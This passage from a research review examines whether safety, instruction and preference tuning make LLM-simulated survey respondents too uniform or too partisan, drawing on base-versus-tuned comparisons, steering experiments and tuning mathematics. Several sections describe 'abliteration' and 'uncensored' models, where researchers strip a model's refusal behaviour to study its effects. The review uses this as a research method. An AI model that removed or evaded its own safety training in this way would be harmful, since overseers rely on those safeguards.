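However, the base models may be somewhat less moderate than they appear. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth pair because its base model always chose whichever option came first. They checked that the other three gave mostly the same answers when the order changed, but a base model that tends to say "Support" in either order would pass that check. Some of the proposals are liberal and others conservative, so a model that supported most of them would look both moderate and inconsistent without having moderate views. Also,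 not all base models are centrist. The one in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) took the liberal group's position on 82% of political survey questions.

The two sets of results fit a model that has learned both to avoid taking sides and to favour liberal answers. It sometimes chooses a neutral option when one is offered, and leans left when there isn't one. Many surveys offer no middle option, so the lean may matter more for silicon samples. Raters who reward socially approved answers would be a more natural explanation for the lean than neutrality training.

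Neither habit necessarily affects personas, because a model's default opinion and its ability to play a role can change separately. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* showed this with deliberately one-sided training on political survey questions. The training made the model's default answer nearly constant and reduced its ability to answer as a stated group. Further training on recognizing which answer fits which group raised that ability to 66%, compared with 46% for the untrained model, but the default stayed at 90% on the side where the first training had put it.

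### Questions that divide people

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how tuning affects disagreement. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambling choices. Each prompt describes a group, such as people from the United States, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each option. A score of 100 means the prediction matches the human answers perfectly, and 0 means it is no better than giving every option the same share.

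To measure how much people disagree on a question, they used normalized entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *n*,

where *p* is the share of people who choose each option and *n* is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly.

Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942 across groups of questions. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, tuning made the predictions worse. In the hypothetical survey, tuning would tend to improve predictions of the Democrats' 80 to 20 split (entropy 0.72) and worsen predictions of the Republicans' 30 to 70 split (0.88). The overall public split of 55 to 45 would be close to the maximum entropy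 (0.99).

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate two effects of tuning. Tuned models gave less evenly spread predictions, which lowered their scores by 1.74 points on average. The other effects of tuning, probably including better use of instructions, raised scores by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. This calculation assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the spread of a model's predictions and its score, which is hard to guarantee.

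Part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may come from predicting nearly equal shares for every option. Such predictions require no information about public opinion, and they look most accurate where people split evenly. Some base models were not far from this. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, scored 1.2 before tuning and 16.6 after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best simulator on the whole benchmark, is a tuned model, though it scored only 40.8.

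Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each option directly, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. When they read the tuned models' probabilities directly too, the scores were far lower, and many fell well below zero. They therefore measured the trade-off with the method that favors tuned models. A silicon sample that collects one answer per persona doesn't use stated percentages, so tuning could reduce its accuracy considerably more. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) similarly reports that tuned models are better at estimating how opinion divides, while base models are better at producing answers that vary.

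### German voters with too much variety

The comparison on German parties is the least consistent with the idea that tuning causes collapse. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* used seven pairs of small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and personas described by age, gender, education, income, employment, left-right position and whether they lived in East Germany. The benchmark was the German Longitudinal Election Study for the 2021 election.

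The researchers looked inside the models for components that make a party's name more likely to come next, rather than counting the models' answers. To find these components, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as the models processed the parties' positions from Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters with parties. They then measured how strongly each persona activated the components for each of six parties, and converted the results into vote shares.

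The base models favoured the far-right AfD, except for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. The tuned versions shifted mainly towards the centre-right CDU, and also towards the parties to its left. Safety tuning might be expected to move models away from the AfD, which could help explain why GPT-3.5, also a tuned model, predicted too few AfD votes. But the shift mainly benefited a conservative party, so it doesn't look like a simple liberal lean. A base model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the distribution closest to the real one.

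The models' predicted votes were mostly more varied than the real ones. The tuned Qwen's predictions had an entropy between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group of personas, which means each group's vote was spread almost evenly over the six parties. Among real voters grouped by left-right position, entropy ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. This is nearly the reverse of the party-line pattern, because the personas disagreed too much within each group and differed too little between groups. Only two models had lower entropy than the real voters, and both were base models.

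A poster summarizing *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* says instead that simulated data "lacks the variance and entropy seen in real survey responses". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the quoted phrase means that entropy varies too little between groups, which the results support.

A model with high internal entropy can also give the same answer every time, if the researcher always takes the most likely one. The strength of an internal signal is not a probability of voting, and may not be on the same scale as one. These results are better evidence that tuning changes which parties a model favours than that it increases or reduces disagreement among simulated voters.

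### What changes along with safety

None of these comparisons isolates safety tuning, because tuning also changes how a model follows instructions, the format of its answers and how closely it matches raters' preferences. Lyman and colleagues note that the later training of Llama 3.1 also covered factual accuracy, languages, mathematics, programming and tool use. Developers rarely publish the full procedure, and they usually teach refusals by mixing them into the instruction-tuning examples rather than in a separate step.

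Researchers comparing a model before and after tuning often have to change the prompt too. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Lyman and colleagues gave them first-person sentences to continue. They gave the tuned models extra instructions, written in the second person for the word lists. Some of the measured difference between base and tuned models may therefore come from the prompts.

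A few model families allow a finer comparison because their developers have released a version from each stage of training. *SimBench* includes one of them, OLMo 2, in three sizes.

| Size (parameters) | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

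Scores fell after instruction tuning at every model size. Preference tuning then lowered the smallest model's score further, recovered most of the middle model's loss, and raised the largest model's score above that of its base version. The first drop is hard to interpret because the measurement method changed at the same time, from reading probabilities to asking for percentages. The method stayed the same in the later stages.

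*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured the spread of answers directly, using personas and questions from the World Values Survey. Before tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a variance ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than people's did. Every tuned model in the study had a ratio below 1. In the Tulu 3 family, which other developers built on Llama, instruction tuning lowered the ratio by 0.63, about half of the original spread, and preference tuning raised it by 0.05. Accuracy hardly changed when the spread fell.

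This is the best evidence so far that later training makes simulated answers less varied, but it casts doubt on the common assumption that preference tuning causes most of the loss. Hu and colleagues explain their trade-off by saying that preference tuning concentrates a model on highly rated answers, yet in both model families the first loss came before that stage. Two families are too few to settle which stage is responsible, and *Emulate or Estimate?* still treats that question as open. Identifying the stage would still not show whether safety tuning is the cause, because instruction tuning can include refusals alongside thousands of harmless examples.

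The same problem affects results that seem to show safety tuning is not a cause. Lyman and colleagues found almost no difference between base and tuned models on party. Safety tuning may have had no effect, or it may have made simulated partisans more reticent while instruction tuning offset this by making them follow the prompt more closely. Such opposite effects are quite plausible, given that Hu and colleagues found both gains and losses.

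The comparisons also leave out the models that most people use. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of their current models, and there is no public base version of Gemini, which gave nearly every persona the same vote. To find out what safety tuning contributes, a researcher has to change only the safety tuning, for example by removing a tuned model's tendency to refuse.

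## Experiments that remove safety training, and measurements inside a model

In the Taiwan study, Ku and colleagues put the same 14 questions to two versions of each model, the developer's release and one with its refusal behaviour removed. If safety training makes simulated respondents too alike, the versions that no longer refuse should give more varied answers. One of the three gave slightly more varied answers than the developer's release, and the other two gave more uniform ones.

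This is evidence against the idea that safety training flattens answers in every model. But the test covers only part of what a model learns in safety training, because a model that no longer refuses can still avoid taking sides. Measurements inside a small model suggest how tuning produces neutral text, but they don't show how it affects simulated respondents.

### Taiwanese respondents without the refusals

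The table shows the results for all the predicted questions together.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refusals removed | Variance ratio, original | Variance ratio, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

If safety training were the main cause of uniform answers in all three models, removing refusals should have moved every variance ratio towards 1. The model with the flattest answers should have gained the most, and the gains should have been largest on the most sensitive questions. Accuracy should have risen too, at least where caution had kept a model from giving a person's likely answer.

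Little of this happened. Gemma 3 had the flattest answers to begin with, and its variance ratio fell by a further 0.22. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for gpt-oss, 2.3 for Gemma 3 and 0.1 for Qwen3.5. Without their refusals, gpt-oss and Gemma 3 did worse than guessing the most popular answer for everyone, which is right 46.6% of the time.

Only gpt-oss changed in the expected direction, giving more varied answers. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training had been limiting that variety. But the model's accuracy also fell, so the extra variety may be noise rather than real disagreement that safety training had hidden. If a model replaces some of its reasonable guesses with random ones, its answers will vary more and match people's answers less often.

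The strongest support for the safety explanation comes from the question about independence or unification. Gemma 3's accuracy on this question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% after its safety training was removed, even though its accuracy on the whole survey fell. With about 600 respondents, this rise is unlikely to be chance, so safety training may well have distorted Gemma 3's answers on the most sensitive subject in Taiwanese politics. However, gpt-oss's accuracy on the same question fell from 28.2% to 18.6%, which left both models far below the random forest's 56.1%. Removal closed only 6.5 points of the 44-point gap between Gemma 3 and the random forest. Most of the difficulty must come from something else, such as the lack of examples of how Taiwanese people use the scale.

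Ku and colleagues conclude that the effects of safety training depend on the model, and that researchers should check each model. That seems right, but the design could have hidden some of the effect, because the population shares in the prompt may have kept both versions' answers spread out. The variance ratios also cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether removing safety training changed the disagreement within parties or the distance between them.

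### Side effects of removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals, commonly called abliteration, can also change the model for reasons unrelated to safety. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 with and without refusals played the research director of an investment fund. Each week for 18 weeks, they predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall.

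The original models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing. Even so, the versions modified to remove refusals predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

Fafuła used one task, in Polish, and models related to, but different from, those in the Taiwan study. Still, the results make the Taiwan findings harder to interpret. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training helped keep Gemma 3's answers diverse, because the answers became more uniform when it was removed. A side effect of removing the training would explain the same result, and could also explain the small increase in variety for gpt-oss.

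Modified models can also differ from the originals in more mundane ways. Fafuła discarded a full run for Gemma because an outdated file in the modified version garbled the prompt. An earlier pilot compared two versions compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold up in the clean comparison. Hobbyists produce many of these modified models, so similar faults could affect any study that relies on them.

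### Neutral answers that are not refusals

Removing refusals, even with no side effects, would test only one part of the safety explanation. A model is not refusing when it answers a question about abortion by giving the case for each side, or when it simulates a respondent who picks "neither support nor oppose". Removing refusals may leave both habits unchanged.

Developers treat refusal and neutrality separately. OpenAI's test for political bias penalizes both personal opinions and unjustified refusals, so a model with a perfect score would be neutral but have few political refusals to remove.

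Training can also make a model both more willing to answer and more even-handed. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer political requests directly and to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Its score for helpful answers rose from 51.6% to 95.1%; refusals and hedging lower this score. Its score for describing the two sides' subjects in a similar way rose from 20.9% to 61.5%.

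Experiments that remove safety training may not eliminate every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have partly different sources inside a model.

The most direct evidence that the effects of political training can remain after a model's refusals are removed also concerns Taiwan. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two models with versions that no longer refuse, using 22 pairs of opposing statements, most of them about Taiwan's status. Scores ranged from −1, for a model that always took Beijing's side, to +1, for one that always took the side of Taiwan's government. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a political stake in the subject, but the scores are based on the models' yes-or-no answers rather than anyone's judgment of tone.

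Removing safety training changed the scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by at most 0.06. Switching the same Chinese statements from the characters used in Taiwan to those used in mainland China had a much larger effect, lowering the original model's score from 0.58 to 0.05. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed more after removal. It stopped refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, in English and in both kinds of Chinese characters. A four-sentence instruction raised the modified model's score to at least 0.93.

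Qwen's answers are partisan rather than neutral, so they show only that a political position can remain after refusals are removed. Bolt's answers to another question are closer to the neutrality at issue in silicon samples. When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, it mostly replied that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers, both with and without its refusal behaviour. Because the reply names NVIDIA, Ko thinks it most likely comes from the company's own later training, which would mean that removing the refusal behaviour left a trained evasion in place.

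Ko's models answered without a persona, and a persona might have changed their answers. Even so, Ko's results limit what the Taiwan survey can show. The survey is a reasonable test of whether the tendency to refuse flattens simulated answers, and that tendency apparently doesn't flatten most of them. The survey is a much weaker test of the effects of neutrality training, or of training on raters' preferences for socially approved answers.

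### "Uncensored" models and the World Values Survey

Another way to test the safety explanation is to use models that never had the developer's safety training. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, did this with Dolphin, a family of freely available models that their makers describe as uncensored. They gave each model up to 35 facts, such as age, religion, education and country, about each of 384 people from the World Values Survey. The model then predicted the person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions.

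On this sample, the uncensored version of Llama 3 was right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for Meta's own version. Sinacola and colleagues then repeated the comparison for groups from different regions and religions, with 384 people in each group. On average, the uncensored versions did about 5 points better for Llama 3 and almost 2 points better for Llama 3.1. For Llama 3, the gain was larger among Southeast Asians (from 52.0% to 59.4%) than among Europeans (from 67.1% to 69.3%).

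The uncensored version of Mistral scored 53%, compared with 63% for the original, which is a clear exception to Sinacola and colleagues' conclusion that uncensored models consistently outperform censored ones. Its score is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, and the 10-point loss is larger than either average gain. The best language models in the study were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which both reached 71% with their safety training in place. Safety training evidently doesn't prevent a model from predicting answers comparatively well, but these two models are much larger than the Dolphin models, so their scores don't show that it is harmless.

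The versions also differ in more than censorship. According to Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3*, the makers of the uncensored Llama 3 trained it in conversation, coding and instruction following, using data they had filtered to remove "alignment and bias". Hugging Face's model card, *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, indicates that they started from the base model, not Meta's chat version. The comparison is therefore between two complete courses of further training of the same base model. Dolphin's makers might have chosen better examples for this task with Llama and worse ones with Mistral.

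Their filtering could also have helped for a reason unrelated to politics. According to the description, it makes the model more compliant, and a more compliant model might more closely follow the instruction to answer as a particular person, whether the question is about abortion or trust in neighbours.

Sinacola and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than the spread of answers. Because accuracy rewards majority answers, the gains for Llama don't show that uncensored respondents disagreed more with one another.

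### A direction that separates the parties

Removal experiments compare a model's answers before and after a change, but they don't show how tuning affected the way the model handles politics. Tam, a political scientist, has looked for that effect inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in both base and tuned versions.

Each layer of a language model represents the input text as a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The numbers reflect features of the text that help predict what comes next, which may include the writer's politics.

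To find out, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, collected 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and ran them through the tuned version of the model. At each layer, Tam trained a simple classifier to tell from the numbers whether a Republican or a Democrat had written the tweet. The classifier learns a weight for each number. If *h* is the list of numbers for a text and *w* is the list of weights, the text's partisan score is

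*s* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*₄₀₉₆*w*₄₀₉₆.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. A text's position along that direction indicates whether the text is more like Republican or Democratic tweets.

In the earliest layers, the classifier did little better than chance. By layer 18, it scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the model carries much more information about party than its answers show.

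Tam then tested whether the direction affects what the model writes, by shifting the model's internal numbers one way or the other along that direction while it completed a sentence. Given "Medicare for All would", the model wrote praise for universal coverage when pushed towards the Democrats and a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed towards the Republicans. The method was not fully reliable, since the model wrote text opposing the repeal of Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it.

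### Tuning and the spread of partisan scores

In a second paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam used the same direction to compare the model before and after tuning. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Many were about contested issues ("Abortion access in America should be"), and others were about history, science or everyday matters like cooking a steak. Tam calculated a partisan score for each sentence from the numbers at layer 18.

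The standard deviation of the scores fell by about 70%, from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the tuned one. The distance between the highest and lowest scores fell from 1.75 to 0.40. The completions changed similarly. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as if written by a member. The tuned model's completions described both organizations from the outside and listed their positions. Its completion on abortion described the subject as complex and summarized the arguments for and against.

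Tam also broke the lists of numbers down into thousands of smaller features and found five that respond to recognizable party messages, such as attacks on Joe Biden or appeals for progressive legislation. Some of the 84 sentences activated these features in the base model, but none did in the tuned model. When Tam artificially activated two of these features, the base model's text changed to match. With the anti-Biden feature activated, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model kept describing them neutrally.

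Tam concludes that tuning cuts the connection between what a model has learned about partisanship and the text it writes, without erasing what it has learned. Tam describes neutrality as what the model produces when it has no strong signal about who is asking. A persona prompt that begins "I am a strong Republican" is such a signal, although it describes the respondent and not the user. If Tam is right, the same model could give balanced answers as an assistant and party-line answers as a simulated voter, which is roughly what comparisons with real surveys have found.

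But the connection must be weakened rather than cut, because in the first paper Tam changed the tuned model's text by pushing the model along the partisan direction as a whole. It is also less certain than it seems that partisan structure survived tuning, because Tam fitted the direction to the tuned model, where it clearly exists, and then applied it to the base model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't safely be read as Republican or Democratic. Fitting a second classifier to the base model would show whether the same structure was there before tuning.

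The narrower spread of scores may not be specifically political either. The 84 sentences activated 706 different features in the base model and only 244 in the tuned one, so tuning seems to have made the model's processing more uniform in general. One feature, which reflects formal writing with numbered lists, contributed most to the tuned model's score on 83 of the 84 sentences. It counts as slightly Republican only because Republican members of Congress used that style more in the tweets. If a model handles almost every prompt in the same formal style, its scores will cluster even if its politics haven't changed. Checking whether the spread shrank just as much along directions unrelated to party would help show whether the change is political or general.

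Like the other comparisons of base and tuned models, this one reflects all of Meta's later training, not only the part concerned with safety or neutrality. It also tests only one model, which has 8 billion parameters and was last updated in 2024. Larger models, or models from developers with different aims, may work differently.

The results are hard to apply to surveys mainly because the task was different. The model completed unfinished sentences, which leave room for arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that this is why its answers were balanced, while other researchers, who mostly use fixed options, find a lean to the left. If so, the model might never show this neutrality in a typical survey.

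Tam's sentences also came without personas, and a direction that separates the parties is designed to measure the distance between them, not disagreement within each party. A closer test would give the same set of Republican personas to the model before and after tuning, and compare how much the personas' answers to a tax or immigration question differ from one another.

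## Explanations that do not depend on safety training

Simulated answers could be too uniform even without safety training. The random forest in the Taiwan study, an ordinary statistical method without safety training, reduced the variation in some answers more than the language models did. A language model might give overly uniform answers because it knows little about each person, because raters rewarded one kind of answer on every subject, because it treats a party label as a full description of someone, or because it handles particular questions oddly.

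These explanations can all be true at once, and none rules out an effect of safety training. But they make different predictions about which questions get flat answers and how far apart the parties end up. Some fit the party-line pattern much better than refusal, neutrality or social approval does.

### Guessing from a short description

A persona prompt says little about a person, so even a perfect method could only guess. If the answer is a number, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average answer of everyone who fits the description. Let X be the description and Y a person's real answer. The variance of the real answers then splits in two, as it did for the parties:

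Var(Y) = Var(average Y given X) + average of Var(Y given X).

The first part is the variance of the best guesses, and R² is its share of the total. Taking square roots gives the variance ratio that a perfect guesser would produce:

variance ratio = √R².

A description that explains a quarter of the variance therefore leaves a variance ratio of 0.5, and one that explains 4% leaves 0.2. In the hypothetical survey at the start of this report, party explains 25% of the variance. The best guess is 0.8 for every Democrat and 0.3 for every Republican, so disagreement within the parties disappears. But the party averages and the gap between them are exactly right, so guessing averages does not push the parties too far apart.

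Many survey questions ask people to pick an option, and guessing the group's most common answer is right most often. When one answer leads in every group, this strategy gives the same guess for the whole sample. When the parties lean in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question, it produces Model B.

Neither loss is inevitable, because answers drawn at random from accurate probabilities would have the right spread however short the descriptions of respondents were. Short descriptions reduce the spread only if the model or the researcher replaces a random draw with a best guess.

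Facts about a person can be weak predictors of their survey answers even when the questions are not political. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. A regression on eleven facts about each person, such as age, education and position, predicted the answers only 1.0% better than a forecast that gave everyone the overall frequency of each answer.

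They also tested fourteen "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on a scale instead of writing text. When they rounded each model's expected score to a single answer, the distribution of answers scored between 0.59 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match with the human distribution. When they drew answers at random from the same probabilities, the scores rose to between 0.83 and 0.96. The regression, which has no safety training, scored 0.64 after rounding, within the range of the language models.

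### Abortion and immigration

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* applies similar reasoning to political questions. Its "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" is that training rewards a model for matching the user's opinion, and that the model does best by always giving the commonest one. The proof is short. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people hold the commonest opinion, *p*₂ the next, and so on, and the model gives each answer with probability *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The chance of a match is

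*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … ≤ *p*₁,

and it reaches *p*₁ when the model always gives the commonest answer.

The researchers looked for this behaviour by asking GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 ANES. They used 395 personas, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion in the data, and left out party and ideology. The table shows how often more than 95% of a group gave, or would give, the same answer.

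| | Abortion | Unauthorized immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% of groups | 30% of groups |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | close to 100% |

The real contrast is probably sharper, because small groups are more likely to be unanimous by chance, and a group with one respondent always is. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, so many groups must have contained only a handful of people.

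On immigration, the models seem to give every persona the most common opinion. About 55% of real respondents chose legal status leading to citizenship for immigrants who meet conditions such as paying back taxes. All four models matched real respondents about 55% of the time, which is roughly what a model would score by choosing that option for every persona. A cautious model might also prefer this option because it avoids both mass deportation and unconditional amnesty, so the result doesn't show whether the models favor it for being common or for being cautious.

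The answers on abortion are a problem for the hypothesis that the models maximize accuracy. When the personas included only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as half of real respondents did. Adding religion changed their most common answer to allowing abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, a position that 23% of respondents held. A model that was good at maximizing accuracy would not get worse when given more information about respondents. The religious label seems instead to have prompted a stereotyped answer.

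There is also a difficulty with where the reward for matching comes from. The first stage of training doesn't reward a model for getting the next word right more often. It rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the word that came next, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the average score,

*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + …,

is highest when every *q* equals the corresponding *p*. If 80% of the relevant texts support a policy, the model does best by giving support a probability of 80%, not 100%. This fits the finding that the base version of Llama 3.1 gave answers that varied more than people's did.

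The researchers' method of collecting answers doesn't explain the uniformity either, because they used the models' probabilities, which put nearly all the weight on one option. Bang and colleagues drew answers at random and still found too little disagreement within parties. If models behave like accuracy maximizers, they most likely learn to do so in later training. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* mentions developers' guardrails as another possible influence, but all four models it studied had been through later training, so it couldn't test either possibility.

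### Rewarding preferred answers on any subject

Preference tuning has a well-known tendency to concentrate a model's answers, and the reason lies in the objective. The standard version makes the model maximize

average reward − β × distance from the original model,

where the reward measures how much raters like an answer. The distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero:

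tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists use the same expression for the energies of particles, where β corresponds to temperature.

The exponential lets a small preference among raters shift the model's answers a lot when β is small. Suppose a model originally splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and raters score the leading answer 1 point higher. With β at 0.25, tuning multiplies the leading answer's odds by *e*⁴, from 1.5 to about 82, which raises its probability from 60% to about 99%. With β at 1, its probability would rise only to 80%. If raters instead preferred the other answer by 1 point, its probability would rise from 40% to 97% at the lower β, so the tuned model does not always favor the original majority's answer.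 If raters liked both answers equally, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

The effect of preference tuning on a silicon sample depends heavily on what raters reward when a prompt contains a persona. If they prefer the same answer from everyone, every persona moves towards it, but they might instead prefer replies that sound in character. Suppose they score the party-line answer half a point higher for both Democrats and Republicans, again with β at 0.25. In the hypothetical survey, support would rise from 80% to 97% among Democrats and fall from 30% to 5% among Republicans, widening the gap between the parties from 50 points to 91. This would produce the party-line pattern without any reward for caution or neutrality. None of the studies described here has measured whether raters reward stereotypical partisans this way, so the example shows only that preference tuning *could* produce the pattern.

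Training may also narrow answers more than the formula requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, learning to produce one rewarded text word by word is easier for a model than spreading its probability correctly over all the rewarded texts. This seems more relevant to essays than to surveys, since a model should be able to represent a 60 to 40 split between "A" and "B" easily.

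### Lost variety in recipes, code and mathematics

If preference tuning or instruction tuning makes answers less varied in general, answers on harmless subjects should become less varied too, and they do. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through the later stages of its training. At each stage they collected 16 replies to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. They studied three versions of the model: Think, which learned to reason at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and a third that skipped the usual stages and had only reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for its answers.

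| Version | Change at instruction tuning | Change at preference tuning | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

On one set of school mathematics problems, 16 replies from a fully tuned model contained little more variety than a single reply. Some of the loss of variety relative to the base model is good, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. On some tasks, though, most of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct replies.

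The largest loss of variety came at instruction tuning, as it did in the Tulu 3 models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the training examples. Think learned from the output of two other models and lost the most variety at that stage. Instruct continued from that point with examples from a wider range of sources and recovered about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. A model can therefore become uniform on any subject by learning from a few models whose own output is uniform.

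Think's loss was largest on conversations about contested values (78%) and on questions that test common misconceptions (79%). The loss on contested values would be expected if safety training were the cause, but the nearly identical loss on misconceptions suggests that safety training isn't needed to explain it. None of these tasks was a survey with personas.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on general requests of the kind people make to an assistant, and found a loss at every later stage of training. In *SimBench*, the same model's predictions of human answers also got worse at every stage. The two declines are probably related, though they may not have the same cause.

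An older result also supports this. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audited Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments, on American political issues. Most of its responses had little spread, and the spread was unrelated to how controversial the issue was. If the model had a special caution about controversy, the two should have been related.

The most controlled evidence comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, whose main experiment used everyday choices, such as those about work and family. Each question offered one action for each side of a cultural difference, such as putting the individual or the group first. The researchers trained copies of three models to favour one side, then asked them to answer from the other side's point of view. As with the political questions, training made the models worse at this, and they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever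 side the prompt asked for. Lowering β, which weakens the pull towards the original model, made the problem worse.

The researchers then tested whether the models could still identify which action belonged to which side, and mostly they could not. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusal, where a model could identify the right answer but did not give it. One-sided reward on a harmless subject can therefore damage a model's ability to play a role without teaching it to avoid anything. However, this damage would make all personas alike, whereas simulated Democrats and Republicans are usually too different from each other.

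### The label in place of the person

That excess distance is what stereotyping would produce. A model that stereotypes lets the party label stand in for the person, and gives the answer for which the party is known. The simplest way to write this down is to let the model stretch each party's distance from the overall average by a factor *s*:

simulated party average = overall average + *s* × (real party average − overall average).

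In the hypothetical survey, setting *s* to 1.6 makes simulated support 95% among Democrats and 15% among Republicans. The overall average is still 55% and the total variance is still 0.2475, so, as with Model B, neither would raise suspicion. But party now accounts for 65% of the variance instead of 25%. Bang and colleagues measured gaps between 1.4 and 2.2 times the real ones, so a factor of 1.6 is not extreme.

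Stereotyping differs from giving each party's most common answer when both parties lean the same way. If real support is 70% in one party and 60% in the other, a model that gives the most common answer would erase the gap. A stereotyping model that widens gaps by the same factor of 1.6 would put support at 73% and 57%, a gap of 16 points instead of 10. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning had a very large effect on simulated confidence in banks, though it hardly matters among real people. This looks like stereotyping, but models that gave every group its majority view could also produce it if the groups' majorities fell on different sides.

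The largest test of whether models answer from a group label rather than from the individual's details used country as the label. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and health. The full profile contained 20 facts about the respondent, including left-right position. Wang then added and removed parts of the profile to see which parts helped Qwen rank the countries correctly.

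When profiles gave only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did equally well. Adding political identity or facts about education, work and income to the short profile lowered the correlation. Giving simulated respondents the wrong country name made the results worse than giving no name, so the model was using the name.

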